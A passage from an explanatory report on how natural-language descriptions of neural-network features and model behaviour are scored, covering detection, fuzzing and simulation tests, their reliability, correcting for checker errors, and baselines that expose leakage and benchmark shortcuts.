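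Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage, and the checker decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature. The answer is yes if the marked tokens are "tight end", but no if the marked token is "about" in a sentence on offensive line coaches, even though the passage is about football.

Paulo and colleagues tested each rule on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. They divided the feature's activations into ten levels from weakest to strongest and took ten passages from each, so a rule could not do well by describing only the strongest activations. One feature fired on the word "buffer", but also on "buff" and "Buffy". A proposer that had seen only the strongest examples defined a buffer as something that separates or protects, and this rule was 74 percent accurate in detection. When the proposer saw examples from all levels, its rule included the other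 words and was 93 percent accurate.

More varied examples don't always help, though. Another feature responded to food, often leftovers. The strongest examples led to a rule about food that was 89 percent accurate, while the mixed examples led to a vague rule about prepositions and articles that was 54 percent accurate, hardly better than guessing.

The saving is large. Paulo and colleagues estimated these costs for scoring rules on 100 passages each, using one open model and one commercial model of the time:

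| Method | Tokens read per feature | Llama 3.1 70B, per 100,000 features | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, whole passage at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Prices have changed since, but at the time detection and fuzzing cost about a fifth as much as the fast version of simulation and about a thirtieth as much as the slow one. The fast version needs the checker's probabilities for tokens inside the prompt. The companies selling the best models did not provide these, so anyone who wanted to use such a model had to use the slow version, which goes token by token. The stronger model, Claude, gave higher scores on average than Llama in simulation, but the two gave similar scores in detection and fuzzing. If the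 choice is between detection with Llama and simulation with Claude, simulation costs more than 300 times as much.

### Whether the cheap scores agree with the expensive one

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 rules in several ways and compared the rankings. Fuzzing and simulation agreed fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.75. This makes sense because a feature is inactive at almost every token, so simulating it mostly means finding the few tokens where it is active. Detection and simulation agreed much less, at 0.44.

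They also asked people to rate how well 81 of the rules fitted passages where the feature was active. The human ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. With so few rules, the order of these three could be chance, but there is no sign that simulation tracks human judgement better than the tests that cost far less. (Two still cheaper methods, including one that only measures how similar a rule and a passage are in a small text-matching model, managed little more than 0.3.)

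When a rule scores well on one test and badly on another, the difference can show what is wrong with the rule. One rule described verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. It scored 0.90 in fuzzing and 0.43 in detection. The checker could recognise the right verb, usually "is", when it was marked, but such verbs are very common, and the rule didn't specify which sentences containing them activate the feature. Another rule, about web addresses that contain a query, scored 0.97 in fuzzing and only 0.19 in simulation. Fuzzing only required the checker to notice whether the marks were on a link, while simulation required it to predict which parts of the link activate the feature, and the rule didn't contain that information. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason.

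Fuzzing has its own weakness, which is that a checker can get most answers right by approving everything. EleutherAI's original version tested each feature on 70 passages, 50 with correct marks and 20 with marks on random inactive tokens. Approving all of them gives 71 percent accuracy but only 50 percent balanced accuracy. EleutherAI found that its checker is good at approving correct marks but "utterly fails" at rejecting incorrect ones, even though random tokens should be easy to reject.

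Detection works poorly for rare features when passages are sampled at random. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01 percent of tokens. A random sample will probably contain neither, so the right answer is no for every passage and the test can't distinguish a good description from a bad one. The experimenter has to add activating passages, as Paulo and colleagues did, and ensure that the checker can't identify them by some other difference.

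### How much the score depends on the set-up

By this point the experimenter has made a lot of choices that have nothing to do with the feature. To find out how much they matter, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one setting at a time and scored the features again. They used autoencoders for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 active features per experiment. The settings were

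- the source of the text (a general collection called the Pile, another web collection called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code)
- the random draw of ten passages from the feature's top 100, which they repeated five times
- the proposer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini)
- the wording of the rule (the original or one of three paraphrases).

For comparison, they also tried three designs of sparse autoencoder, since differences between designs are what researchers often use these scores to measure.

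Their main statistic, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the setting changes, and around 0 if the old score is no guide to the new one. By convention, anything under 0.5 is poor and anything over 0.75 is good. In each cell the first figure is for Pythia and the second for Apertus:

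| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Proposer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores stayed fairly stable when only the wording changed. But after a new random draw, a feature's old score barely predicted its new one. Van der Ben and colleagues traced some of the variation in Pythia's simulation scores to the settings and the autoencoder's design. They attribute 50 percent of that variation to the draw, 38 percent to the source of text and 2 percent to the design. (These figures are from their detailed table. Their main text gives 59 percent for the draw.) For detection, the source of text mattered most, accounting for 60 percent on Pythia and 46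 percent on Apertus.

Some of the variation in scores between sources may reflect real differences in how a feature behaves. A feature that responds to programming, for example, should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the Pile and C4 are both general collections, and scores from one poorly predicted scores from the other.

The rankings of features also mostly changed from one draw to another. Two random sets of ten features out of 250 would have 0.4 features in common on average. When van der Ben and colleagues compared the ten best features by simulation score from two draws, the overlap was no larger than that. With detection scores, the overlap was about twice the chance level on Pythia and at chance on Apertus. Paraphrasing changed the rankings far less, and on Apertus about nine of the top ten features stayed the same by either score. Someone who uses one draw to pick the "most interpretable"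 features for closer study is therefore picking them more or less at random.

Averaged over many features, detection scores were steadier than simulation scores. Across the five draws on Pythia, the detection average stayed between 0.61 and 0.63, while the simulation average ranged from −0.12 to 0.52. Detection had poor reliability partly because nearly all the features had similar scores, which left few lasting differences to find. For one feature, the five draws produced almost identical rules and detection gave 0.65 every time, but simulation scores ran from −0.18 to 0.73, a spread that differences in the rules can hardly explain.

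These results probably understate how well simulation works as Bills and colleagues designed it. Van der Ben and colleagues asked for one number per passage instead of one per token, so each correlation is based on far fewer points. With ten or twenty passages, two unrelated lists of numbers will typically have a correlation 0.2 or 0.3 away from zero. Their fuzzing scores need similar caution, because the averages were mostly between 0.51 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. A checker that is close to guessing will give inconsistent scores even if the method is good.

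Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several random draws, reporting how well the scores agree, and being wary of any comparison where the intraclass correlation is below 0.5. They used Gemini Flash as the checker throughout, so their figures don't include variation from using a different one.

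## Choosing the checker and measuring its errors

A rule's predictive score also depends on the checker. If the checker can't recognise sarcasm, the rule "is sarcastic" will score badly even when it is true. The experimenter therefore needs to choose a checker that can apply the rules and to estimate how often it is wrong.

### Crowd workers, experts and models

Crowd workers are the usual human checkers. In 2022 Zhong and colleagues paid them 4 cents per task, or roughly $18 an hour. D5's workers had to pass a test of eight easy questions with at most one mistake, and they earned about $12 an hour. At that rate, testing a rule on fewer than 200 texts cost about $70. A model is far cheaper. Paulo and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B could score a description by detection for about half a cent.

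Crowd workers can apply rules in everyday language, but some rules need an expert. Zhong and colleagues think it takes medical training to judge reliably whether a report of drug use "mentions psychedelics, such as LSD and shrooms". In another of their examples, only a lawyer can reliably judge whether a contract "contains a license grant that is irrevocable". They left such rules out when they chose 21 discoveries for people to check, so D5's human scores cover only rules that a layperson can judge.

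Expertise doesn't help when people interpret a word differently. The 2022 paper cites research in which people from different social backgrounds disagreed about whether a sentence was offensive. Zhong and colleagues define a rule as true when most crowd workers say it is, so recruiting a different crowd could change the score of "is offensive". Even a plain rule like "mentions people" can be unclear when a text mentions only one person, as in "I woke up this morning". Rewriting the rule as "mentions one or more humans" settles that case. For "offensive", the experimenter has to decide whose interpretation counts and recruit those people. A single model will give one answer per text, so its answers won't show that people disagree.

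A weak checker may give a true hypothesis a low score because it can't apply the hypothesis correctly. To compare checkers, Zhong and colleagues gave each one the human-written descriptions of their 54 datasets and measured how often it picked the right text from a pair. Larger checkers did better, and so did fine-tuned ones. But even the best, with 11 billion parameters, had an average accuracy "much lower than 1". Some of the shortfall may come from the descriptions, since at least one was wrong (it described sentences as "subjective" when they were really film reviews). Still, the researchers concluded that the automatic score might not yet be good enough to replace human evaluation.

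One of their true rules was that spam messages contain more hyperlinks. The checker was worse than a simple program at spotting hyperlinks, and the researchers give most of the credit to the proposer, which was 16 times larger. To confirm that links mattered, they gave a spam classifier ten of their own research messages. It labelled all ten as spam with links and none without them. A few lines of code can check rules about links, length or particular words better than a model can.

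A strong model can interpret more rules than a weak one, but it also has more background knowledge. If it has to predict cabin class from an airline review, it may use that knowledge instead of the rule, which is why the rule-free baseline matters. Even if it only has to judge whether a review complains about legroom, it may answer yes for one that merely calls the seat hard, because it can infer what the rule is meant to predict.

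There is some evidence that strong models can stand in for careful human readers. D5's researchers rated how relevant each rule was to the user's goal, and better models agreed with them more. The rank correlation with the researchers' ratings was 0.10 for crowd workers, 0.19 for GPT-3.5, 0.30 for Claude 1.3 and 0.45 for GPT-4. However, all three models are from 2023 or earlier, and the ratings measured relevance rather than truth.

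### The same rules scored by people and by a model

D5 allows a direct comparison, because Zhong and colleagues published both a model's score and a human score for thirteen rules. The model was Flan-T5, which they had fine-tuned on crowd workers' ratings of 3,138 pairs of a rule and a text. They made sure that it never scored a problem whose ratings it had trained on. Both scores are V, the share of texts in one collection that fit the rule minus the share in the other. These are seven of the thirteen:

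| Rule (shortened) | V from the model | V from people |
|---|---|---|
| References pop culture | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Uses vivid imagery and metaphors | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Mentions lack of legroom | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Argues for fair treatment of immigrants | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Contains business or finance keywords | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Discusses coronavirus-related topics | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Mentions children or family | 0.11 | 0.08 |

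The model's score was higher for every rule, often more than twice as high. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 71 percent, so the model was fairly good at ranking the differences by size but poor at estimating how large they were. The scores for vivid imagery differed by a factor of five, perhaps because people disagree about what counts as vivid. But "lack of legroom" is very concrete, and the model's score for it was still more than twice the other.

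Selection could explain some of the gap, because only the people scored held-out texts, but probably not most of it. The published p-values imply a standard error for legroom of about 0.03 for the model and 0.05 for the people. Picking the best of sixty equally good candidates would inflate the model's score by about 0.06, while the gap is 0.22. The model and the people must have judged many texts differently. This doesn't show that the people were right, because their mistakes also change V.

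### How errors shrink a difference or create one

A checker can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of texts fitting the rule to which it says yes, and its specificity is the share of the other texts to which it says no. If the rule is true of a share t of a collection, the checker will say yes to

observed rate = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts correct yeses and the second counts false ones. Suppose a rule is true of 30 percent of collection A and 10 percent of collection B, and the checker has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The observed rates are

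- A: 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 41 percent
- B: 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.2 = 0.09 + 0.18 = 27 percent.

Both rates are too high, and the gap of 20 points has shrunk to 14. Subtracting one equation from the other shows why:

observed V = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true V

Statisticians call the factor in brackets Youden's J. It is 0.7 here and would be 0 for a checker that guesses. As long as J is positive and the same in both collections, errors make a real difference look smaller but can't create one or reverse it.

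This may explain part of the gap in D5. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that crowd workers labelling images were wrong about 23 percent of the time. If that rate holds for both kinds of mistake, J is 0.54, and a true V of 0.30 would be measured as 0.16. D5 averaged three workers' ratings, which reduces random scatter but not this shrinkage, because the average has the same expected value as a single rating. A majority vote would have cut the error rate from 23 to 13 percent if the workers' mistakes were independent. D5's workers had passed a test and were reading text, so their error rate may have been lower than 23 percent.

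The checker's errors are more dangerous when its error rates differ between the collections. Suppose a rule is true of 20 percent of the texts in both A and B, and the checker's sensitivity is 0.9 in both, but its specificity is 0.8 in A and 0.9 in B. The observed rates are then 34 percent in A and 26 percent in B. This 8-point gap is entirely due to the checker's errors, and testing more texts makes it look more certain.

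D5 also reports a human score of eight points for the rule that women's accounts of happy moments mention children or family more often than men's. Zhong and colleagues warn that workers who associate women with family life might produce such a result on their own, if they are more likely to read an unclear account as being about family when a woman seems to have written it. The researchers have no evidence that this happened, but V alone can't rule it out.

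Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a checker's errors can vary between two sources. Two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions, and two other models judged whether each answer was correct. These are the values of J:

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3's answers | J on Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
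| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at telling Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Deciding whether an exam answer is correct is harder than deciding whether a response contains a table, so J should be higher for most rules. But researchers often use rules to compare the responses of two language models, and they can't assume that a checker is equally accurate on both.

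### Correcting the score with a small human-labelled sample

If the experimenter knows the checker's error rates, the first equation can be solved for the true rate:

t = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For collection A this gives (0.41 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 0.30, and for B it gives 0.10, so the gap is back to 20 points. The formula, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models.

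To estimate the error rates, people label a small random sample that the checker also labels. Suppose people read 100 texts from A and find that the rule is true of 30. The checker says yes to 27 of those 30 and to 14 of the other 70, so its estimated sensitivity is 0.9 and its estimated specificity is 0.8. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.05, and dividing by J magnifies the uncertainty.

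Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this with prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which skips the error rates. It starts from the human labels and uses the checker only for an adjustment:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (checker's rate in the large set − checker's rate in the sample)

If the checker says yes more often in the large set than in the sample, the sample probably contained too few texts that fit the rule, and the estimate goes up. Plain PPI sets λ to 1. A refined version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the most precise result, which is lower when the checker is less reliable. Their formulas give these standard errors for collection A, with 100 texts labelled by people and another 10,000 by the checker alone:

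| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The 100 human labels alone | 4.6 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.4 |
| PPI | 4.0 |
| PPI++ | 3.5 |

With this checker, the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the checker. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference (PPI) is always more precise than Rogan–Gladen when the samples are large.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out how good a checker must be for a correction based on its error rates to beat human labels alone. They want to certify that a language model's failure rate is below some limit, and their test demands a wider safety margin when there are few human labels. For a true rate t close to the limit, their condition becomes

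(sensitivity + specificity − 1)² > [t × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) + (1 − t) × specificity × (1 − specificity)] / [t × (1 − t)]

For collection A the left side is 0.49 and the right side is 0.66, so the checker isn't good enough. If its specificity were 0.9, the two sides would be 0.64 and 0.43, and the checker would be good enough. PPI usually did better in their experiments too, but they prefer to estimate the error rates because these show what kind of mistakes the checker makes. For instance, they found that a checker for toxic comments had higher sensitivity and fewer false alarms with several prompts combined than with either of two single prompts.

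They also tested human-labelled samples of 25 to 100 comments. The estimated error rates were right on average, and their spread fell with the square root of the sample size, so halving the uncertainty takes four times as many labels. No practical method did as well as a test given the exact error rates. The researchers also advise against choosing a checker using the same labels that measure its errors, because the chosen checker's error rates will look lower than they are.

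Very small samples can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measures how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For one set of films, the specificity estimate used only three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The labelling form also showed the judge's verdict, which may have biased people's answers towards it. It is safer to hide the checker's answers until people have given theirs.

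To correct a difference, the experimenter needs human labels from both collections. In Fiedler's biology test, a comparison that reused error rates measured only once put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. With 100 human labels from each collection in the worked example, PPI++ gives the gap of 20 points a standard error of 4.4 points, against 5.5 for the human labels alone. The checker's 20,000 answers therefore reduce the standard error as much as about 57 extra human labels per collection would. If the checker's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the standard error would be 2.9 points, which would take about 360 human labels per collection to reach with human labels alone. With either checker, 100 human labels per collection are too few to establish a difference as small as D5's 0.03 for "mention disasters and crimes".

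### Choosing which cases people rate

Human labels are expensive, so it helps to collect them where they are most informative. Oikarinen and colleagues did this for descriptions of neurons in two image-recognition networks. Crowd workers saw a description with fifteen images and selected the images that fit it. The score was the correlation between the workers' answers and the neuron's activations, estimated over the full set of 50,000 images, not just those that activated the neuron most.

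Having three workers label every image would cost about $600 per description. Labeling a random sample is cheaper, but most things that descriptions mention are rare, so a few hundred random images may include almost none of them. Labeling errors also distort the score more when the thing described is rare. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 1 percent of images that contain a lizard, and its description is "lizards". With perfect labels, the correlation between the labels and the neuron's firing would be 1. With single workers who are wrong 23 percent of the time, false yeses would outnumber correct ones by about thirty to one, and the correlation would be about 0.13.

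The researchers chose the images with SigLIP, a model that takes little compute and estimates how well an image matches a phrase. They favoured images that should contribute most to the correlation, mainly those where the neuron is very active and SigLIP finds a match. They drew a fifth of the sample at random, so that images SigLIP had misjudged could still appear. They then weighted each image in inverse proportion to its chance of selection, which removes the bias from selecting images this way. The method needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy. Zhong and colleagues had suggested a similar approach for D5, in which the automatic checker would choose the texts for people to read.

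The researchers combined the workers' answers with Bayes' rule instead of a majority vote. Suppose an image has a 5 percent chance of fitting the description before anyone looks at it, and each worker is wrong 23 percent of the time. If two of three workers say yes, a majority vote counts the image as a match, but the probability that it fits is only 15 percent. If all three say yes, the probability is 66 percent. The starting probability can also come from SigLIP. If SigLIP's estimate is 50 percent, two yeses out of three raise it to 77 percent. This cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three.

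Together, the two techniques cut the study's cost from about $90,000 to $2,160. The $2,160 paid for testing 1,000 pairs of a neuron and a description, each on 180 images with three ratings per image, at 0.4 cents per rating. The descriptions were poor. Even the best of the five methods used to write them averaged a correlation of only about 0.2.

That method, Linear Explanations, also used SigLIP to find its descriptions, so a human score that takes its starting probabilities from SigLIP could favour it. It still came first when the researchers combined the ratings without SigLIP, though by less. On a small budget, SigLIP alone was nearly as accurate as the human study, with an error only about 15 percent higher, but the researchers still regard human evaluation as the gold standard.

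## Measuring what can be predicted without the rule

Even an accurate checker can get a high score that has little to do with the rule. The airline's checker got 120 of the 200 reviews right with the rule, but it got 112 right without it. A raw score can flatter a rule for three reasons:

- The checker works out the outcome from its own knowledge. A review that mentions champagne is probably from first class, whatever the rule.
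- The construction of the cases gives the outcome away. If the airline had kept only the first fifty words of every economy review, the checker could go by length.
- The rule names the hidden label without describing what decides it. "Comes from an economy passenger" identifies the economy reviews but reveals nothing about what those passengers write.

A control that exposes one of these problems can miss another, so an experimenter needs several.

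### Checkers that already know the answer

The benchmark in *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) contains only questions without an objective answer, such as moral dilemmas. To show why, *ALMANACS* gives the example of a model that usually answers calculus questions correctly. A calculus lesson offered as an "explanation" of the model's behaviour would help a checker predict its answers, even if the lesson's author knew nothing about the model. In the benchmark, the checker, GPT-4, had to predict how likely a small language model was to answer yes. It saw ten similar questions with the model's answers and, in some conditions, explanations of those answers.

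On average over twelve topics, GPT-4 predicted no better with any of the four kinds of explanation tested than it did without explanations. The test could detect a good explanation, because GPT-4 improved when it received explanations that the researchers knew to be true. Simple statistical methods sometimes did better than GPT-4. For one of the two models, on the topic of harmful requests, a logistic regression fitted to earlier answers had an error of 0.08 (measured as KL divergence, where 0 is perfect). GPT-4's error was 0.11 without explanations and 0.09 with the most helpful ones.

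In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had a checker predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that sorts short biographies by profession. The explanations were lists of words for the concepts the classifier relied on. When the checker, GPT-4o-mini, could see the names of the professions, its scores were no different with explanations than without. The researchers suggested that the checker "shortcuts the task and ignores concepts".

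In 2026, Poché and colleagues tested this suspicion with four other checkers. They chose texts so that the classifier labeled about half of them correctly. A checker that always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5. But checkers given only a description of the task and the class names, and none of the classifier's predictions, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Matching the classifier wherever it was right contributes at most 0.5, so these checkers must also have predicted at least 40 percent of its errors. Presumably the same texts mislead both the checkers and the classifier.

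Explanations typically raised the scores of three checkers by only one to three points, and they lowered the scores of the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B. The quality of the explanation hardly seemed to matter. For the class "dentist", one method showed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another showed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the class, yet both methods averaged 0.712 on the group of professions that included dentists.

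Film reviews gave the most direct evidence that the checkers were solving the classifier's task instead of predicting its output. Given only the class names, every checker matched the true sentiment more than 90 percent of the time, but matched the classifier only about half the time. Instructing one checker to copy the classifier even when they disagreed generally lowered the checker's scores. The explanations did help, most of all with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. Poché and colleagues' checkers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger models may behave differently.

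Using human checkers doesn't solve the problem, because it is hard to ensure that they predict from the explanation and not from their knowledge of the world (*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, 2024).

Studies usually account for what a checker can predict without the rule by reporting its gain over a rule-free baseline. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two checkers on the same examples, one with explanations and one without, and subtracts the second checker's accuracy from the first's. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), people and language models predict a model's behaviour before and after seeing its explanations, and the researchers test whether the predictions improve.

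A hypothesis can also make a checker's predictions worse. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which five checkers, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, predicted how a model would respond to changed versions of a prompt. The model's explanation gave them no advantage over reading the transcript alone. After further training, the model's explanations helped the weaker checkers but hurt the stronger ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

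*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) was more favourable, finding that models' explanations of themselves contain useful predictive information for every model tested. The two studies used different tasks, which may account for the disagreement. They also measured the gain differently. A plain difference in accuracy shrinks as the checker gets better, because a checker that is right 95 percent of the time without the rule can gain at most five points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* uses a normalised gain designed to remain informative as models improve.

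### Cases that give the answer away

A checker with no relevant knowledge can also score well if the cases contain clues. Chen examined four public systems for scoring descriptions of neurons and features and found such clues in three.

One of the three is Neuronpedia, a website that stores feature descriptions and their test results. In a typical fuzzing test there, a language model judges the marked tokens in twenty passages that activate the feature and five that don't. For the GPT-2 features that Chen studied, the site cut each passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, which was on the ninth token in 91 percent of the activating passages. Correct marks therefore almost always included the ninth token, while incorrect marks almost never did. Someone could answer yes whenever the ninth token was marked, without reading the description or the passage.

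Chen compared such shortcuts with the models' stored answers, using 1,001 tests of 500 randomly chosen features:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shortcut: yes if the centre token has a mark | 0.979 |
| Shortcut: yes or no from the number of marks | 0.969 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reading the description | 0.864 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reading the description | 0.812 |

The models' overall average was 0.838. Counting marks works because the software uses different formulas for activating and non-activating passages. All the non-activating passages for a feature get the same number of marks, usually more than the activating passages get (an average of 3.6, against 1.9).

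The figure of 0.979 is uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store which tokens it marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the incorrect marks were in random positions, the centre shortcut would score 0.880, which is not clearly better than the models. The counting shortcut doesn't depend on where those marks are, so its score of 0.969 is more reliable.

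EleutherAI's current software no longer centres the passages by default, which removes one clue, but it introduces another by putting a mark at the same position in every non-activating passage. Only 4.3 percent of activating passages have a mark there. Answering no whenever that position has a mark, and yes otherwise, is right for all the non-activating passages and 95.7 percent of the activating ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Chen also found that the software had shown the proposer 10 of the 50 test passages for every feature, so the test was not fully held out.

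The files of OpenAI's simulation-based neuron benchmark list each neuron's five most strongly activating passages first. For 400 neurons, Chen predicted 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for everything else. These predictions had an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's published predictions. GPT-4 did not see the order of the passages, so it can't have used this shortcut. The result shows how high a method can score without distinguishing between tokens in the same passage.

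A small example shows why. Suppose one passage has activations 0, 9 and 3, another has 0, 0 and 0, and someone predicts 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second. The correlation is 0.60, even though the predictions contain no information about which token matters. Chen separates the two kinds of success with this formula:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

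Here r_w is the correlation within passages, after subtracting each passage's average from its tokens, and r_b is the correlation between the passage averages. η² is the share of the variation in the true activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. In the example, the predictions don't vary within a passage, so η̂ is 1 and the first term is zero. The whole score comes from the second term, 1 × 0.60 × 1.

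To remove the position clue, Chen cut new 64-token passages at random points, so that the strongest activation could be anywhere in a passage. On these passages, Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, scored 0.331 with the right descriptions and almost nothing with shuffled ones. About 0.285 of the 0.331 came from ranking tokens within a passage, so Jev was doing much more than identifying the active passages.

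An open 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.194 on the same passages with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones, so it evidently used the descriptions too. But a shortcut that used each feature's true activations to look up its best position scored 0.171, and the model beat it on only 25 of the 49 features.

Chen proposes publishing every score beside the best score that a rule-free shortcut gets on the same cases. The experimenter should choose the shortcuts beforehand, because the best of many chosen afterwards will look good partly by luck. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing scores fail this comparison, at 0.838 against the shortcut's 0.979. The descriptions may still be right, but these scores are not evidence that they are.

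Better test cases would remove the problem. For fuzzing, Chen suggests giving each non-activating passage the pattern of marks from a randomly chosen activating one. The marks then carry no information about the answer, so any shortcut that uses only the marks will score 0.5 on average. Chen proved this mathematically but didn't build such a test.

A clue that raises all scores equally would do little harm to someone who only wants to know which features have the best descriptions. Chen tested whether the position clue changes the order of features, and did not find that it does. Jev's average score was 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages and 0.331 on the new ones, but the two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73. Its scores on Neuronpedia's passages had a weaker correlation, 0.51, with the scores of a shortcut that always predicts the centre token. (The new passages were also longer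 and included more non-activating text, so the clue may not explain the whole drop in the average.)

This is weak reassurance, since it comes from one checker and 49 features. When Chen tried the same test on artificial scores, the test did not detect a distorted ranking until the position clue had a weight of about 60 percent. There is also little direct evidence about whether the stored models used the clues. In the first 50 features, each model had only 16 cases where the centre mark pointed to the wrong answer, and it answered 14 or 15 of them correctly. It is still unknown whether the number of marks influenced the models.

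### Rules that only name the label

Hiding what the labels mean is one way to stop a checker from using its own knowledge. *ConSim* replaced "surgeon" with "Class_0", so the checker had to work out from the explanations and examples which texts belonged to that class. With the names hidden, explanations clearly improved the scores.

But this can give credit to a different kind of worthless rule. Suppose the airline calls its two collections A and B. Without a rule, a checker can only guess, and gets 100 of the 200 reviews right. Given the rule "group A flew economy", it can use what it knows about air travel, and gets 112 right. That is a gain of twelve correct answers from a rule that doesn't describe anything about the reviews.

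Poché and colleagues turned this trick into a baseline called classes-as-concepts, which explains a text in Class_0 with just the word "surgeon". When the checker could already see the class names, this explanation was no better than none. With the names hidden, it beat every real method, scoring on average 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the best real method, a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's explanations therefore raised the score by about 0.12, less than explanations that contained no information about the classifier. We can't tell from the score alone how much of the 0.12 came from describing the classifier's behaviour.

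Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't be enough, because synonyms and related words also reveal the class. For example, a reader can identify the class "dentist" from "D.D.S." and "teeth".

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, had earlier tried to separate help from leakage by calculation. They studied models that answer a question and then explain that one answer. Such an explanation can give the answer away. For example, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" leaves little doubt that the model chose "exhaustion". The checker, which they called the observer, was T5, a small language model that they trained to predict the other model's answers. For each question, it made separate predictions from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.

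An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation alone. The gain on a question is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score, or LAS, averages the gain separately for the two groups and then gives the groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (average gain where the explanation leaks + average gain where it doesn't)

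Suppose 900 of 1,000 explanations leak, meaning they give the answer away. On those 900 questions, the observer gets 630 right from the question alone and all 900 with the explanation, a gain of 30 points. On the other 100, it gets 60 right without the explanation and 50 with it, a loss of 10 points. The overall gain is 26 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so the loss on the non-leaking explanations lowers it to (30 − 10)/2 = 10 points.

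The adjustment made a large difference to real explanations. One model in this comparison wrote each explanation after seeing its own answer:

| Task | Explanations by | Observer's accuracy | LAS (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions | people | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Common-sense questions | the model | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | people | 98.4% | 4.3 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | the model | 99.97% | 4.3 |

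On the common-sense questions, the observer was more accurate with the model's explanations than with people's, but the model's explanations had a much lower LAS. In the sentence task, accuracy was 99.97 percent, but the adjusted gain was only about four points.

Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since it is hard to explain a choice well without revealing it. By the observer's estimate, people's explanations leaked about 85 percent of the time for the common-sense questions and 97 percent for the sentence task. When crowd workers rated the explanations, leakage predicted their ratings better than anything else the researchers measured, while LAS did not correlate well with them. Human ratings are therefore a poor way to control for leakage.

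LAS has a statistical weakness when nearly all explanations leak. If 97 percent leak, the other 3 percent still get half the weight, so each non-leaking explanation counts about 32 times as much as a leaking one. The score also depends on which model is the observer. For the sentence task, replacing T5 with RoBERTa changed the LAS of people's explanations from 4.3 to −1.1 and changed the order of the methods.

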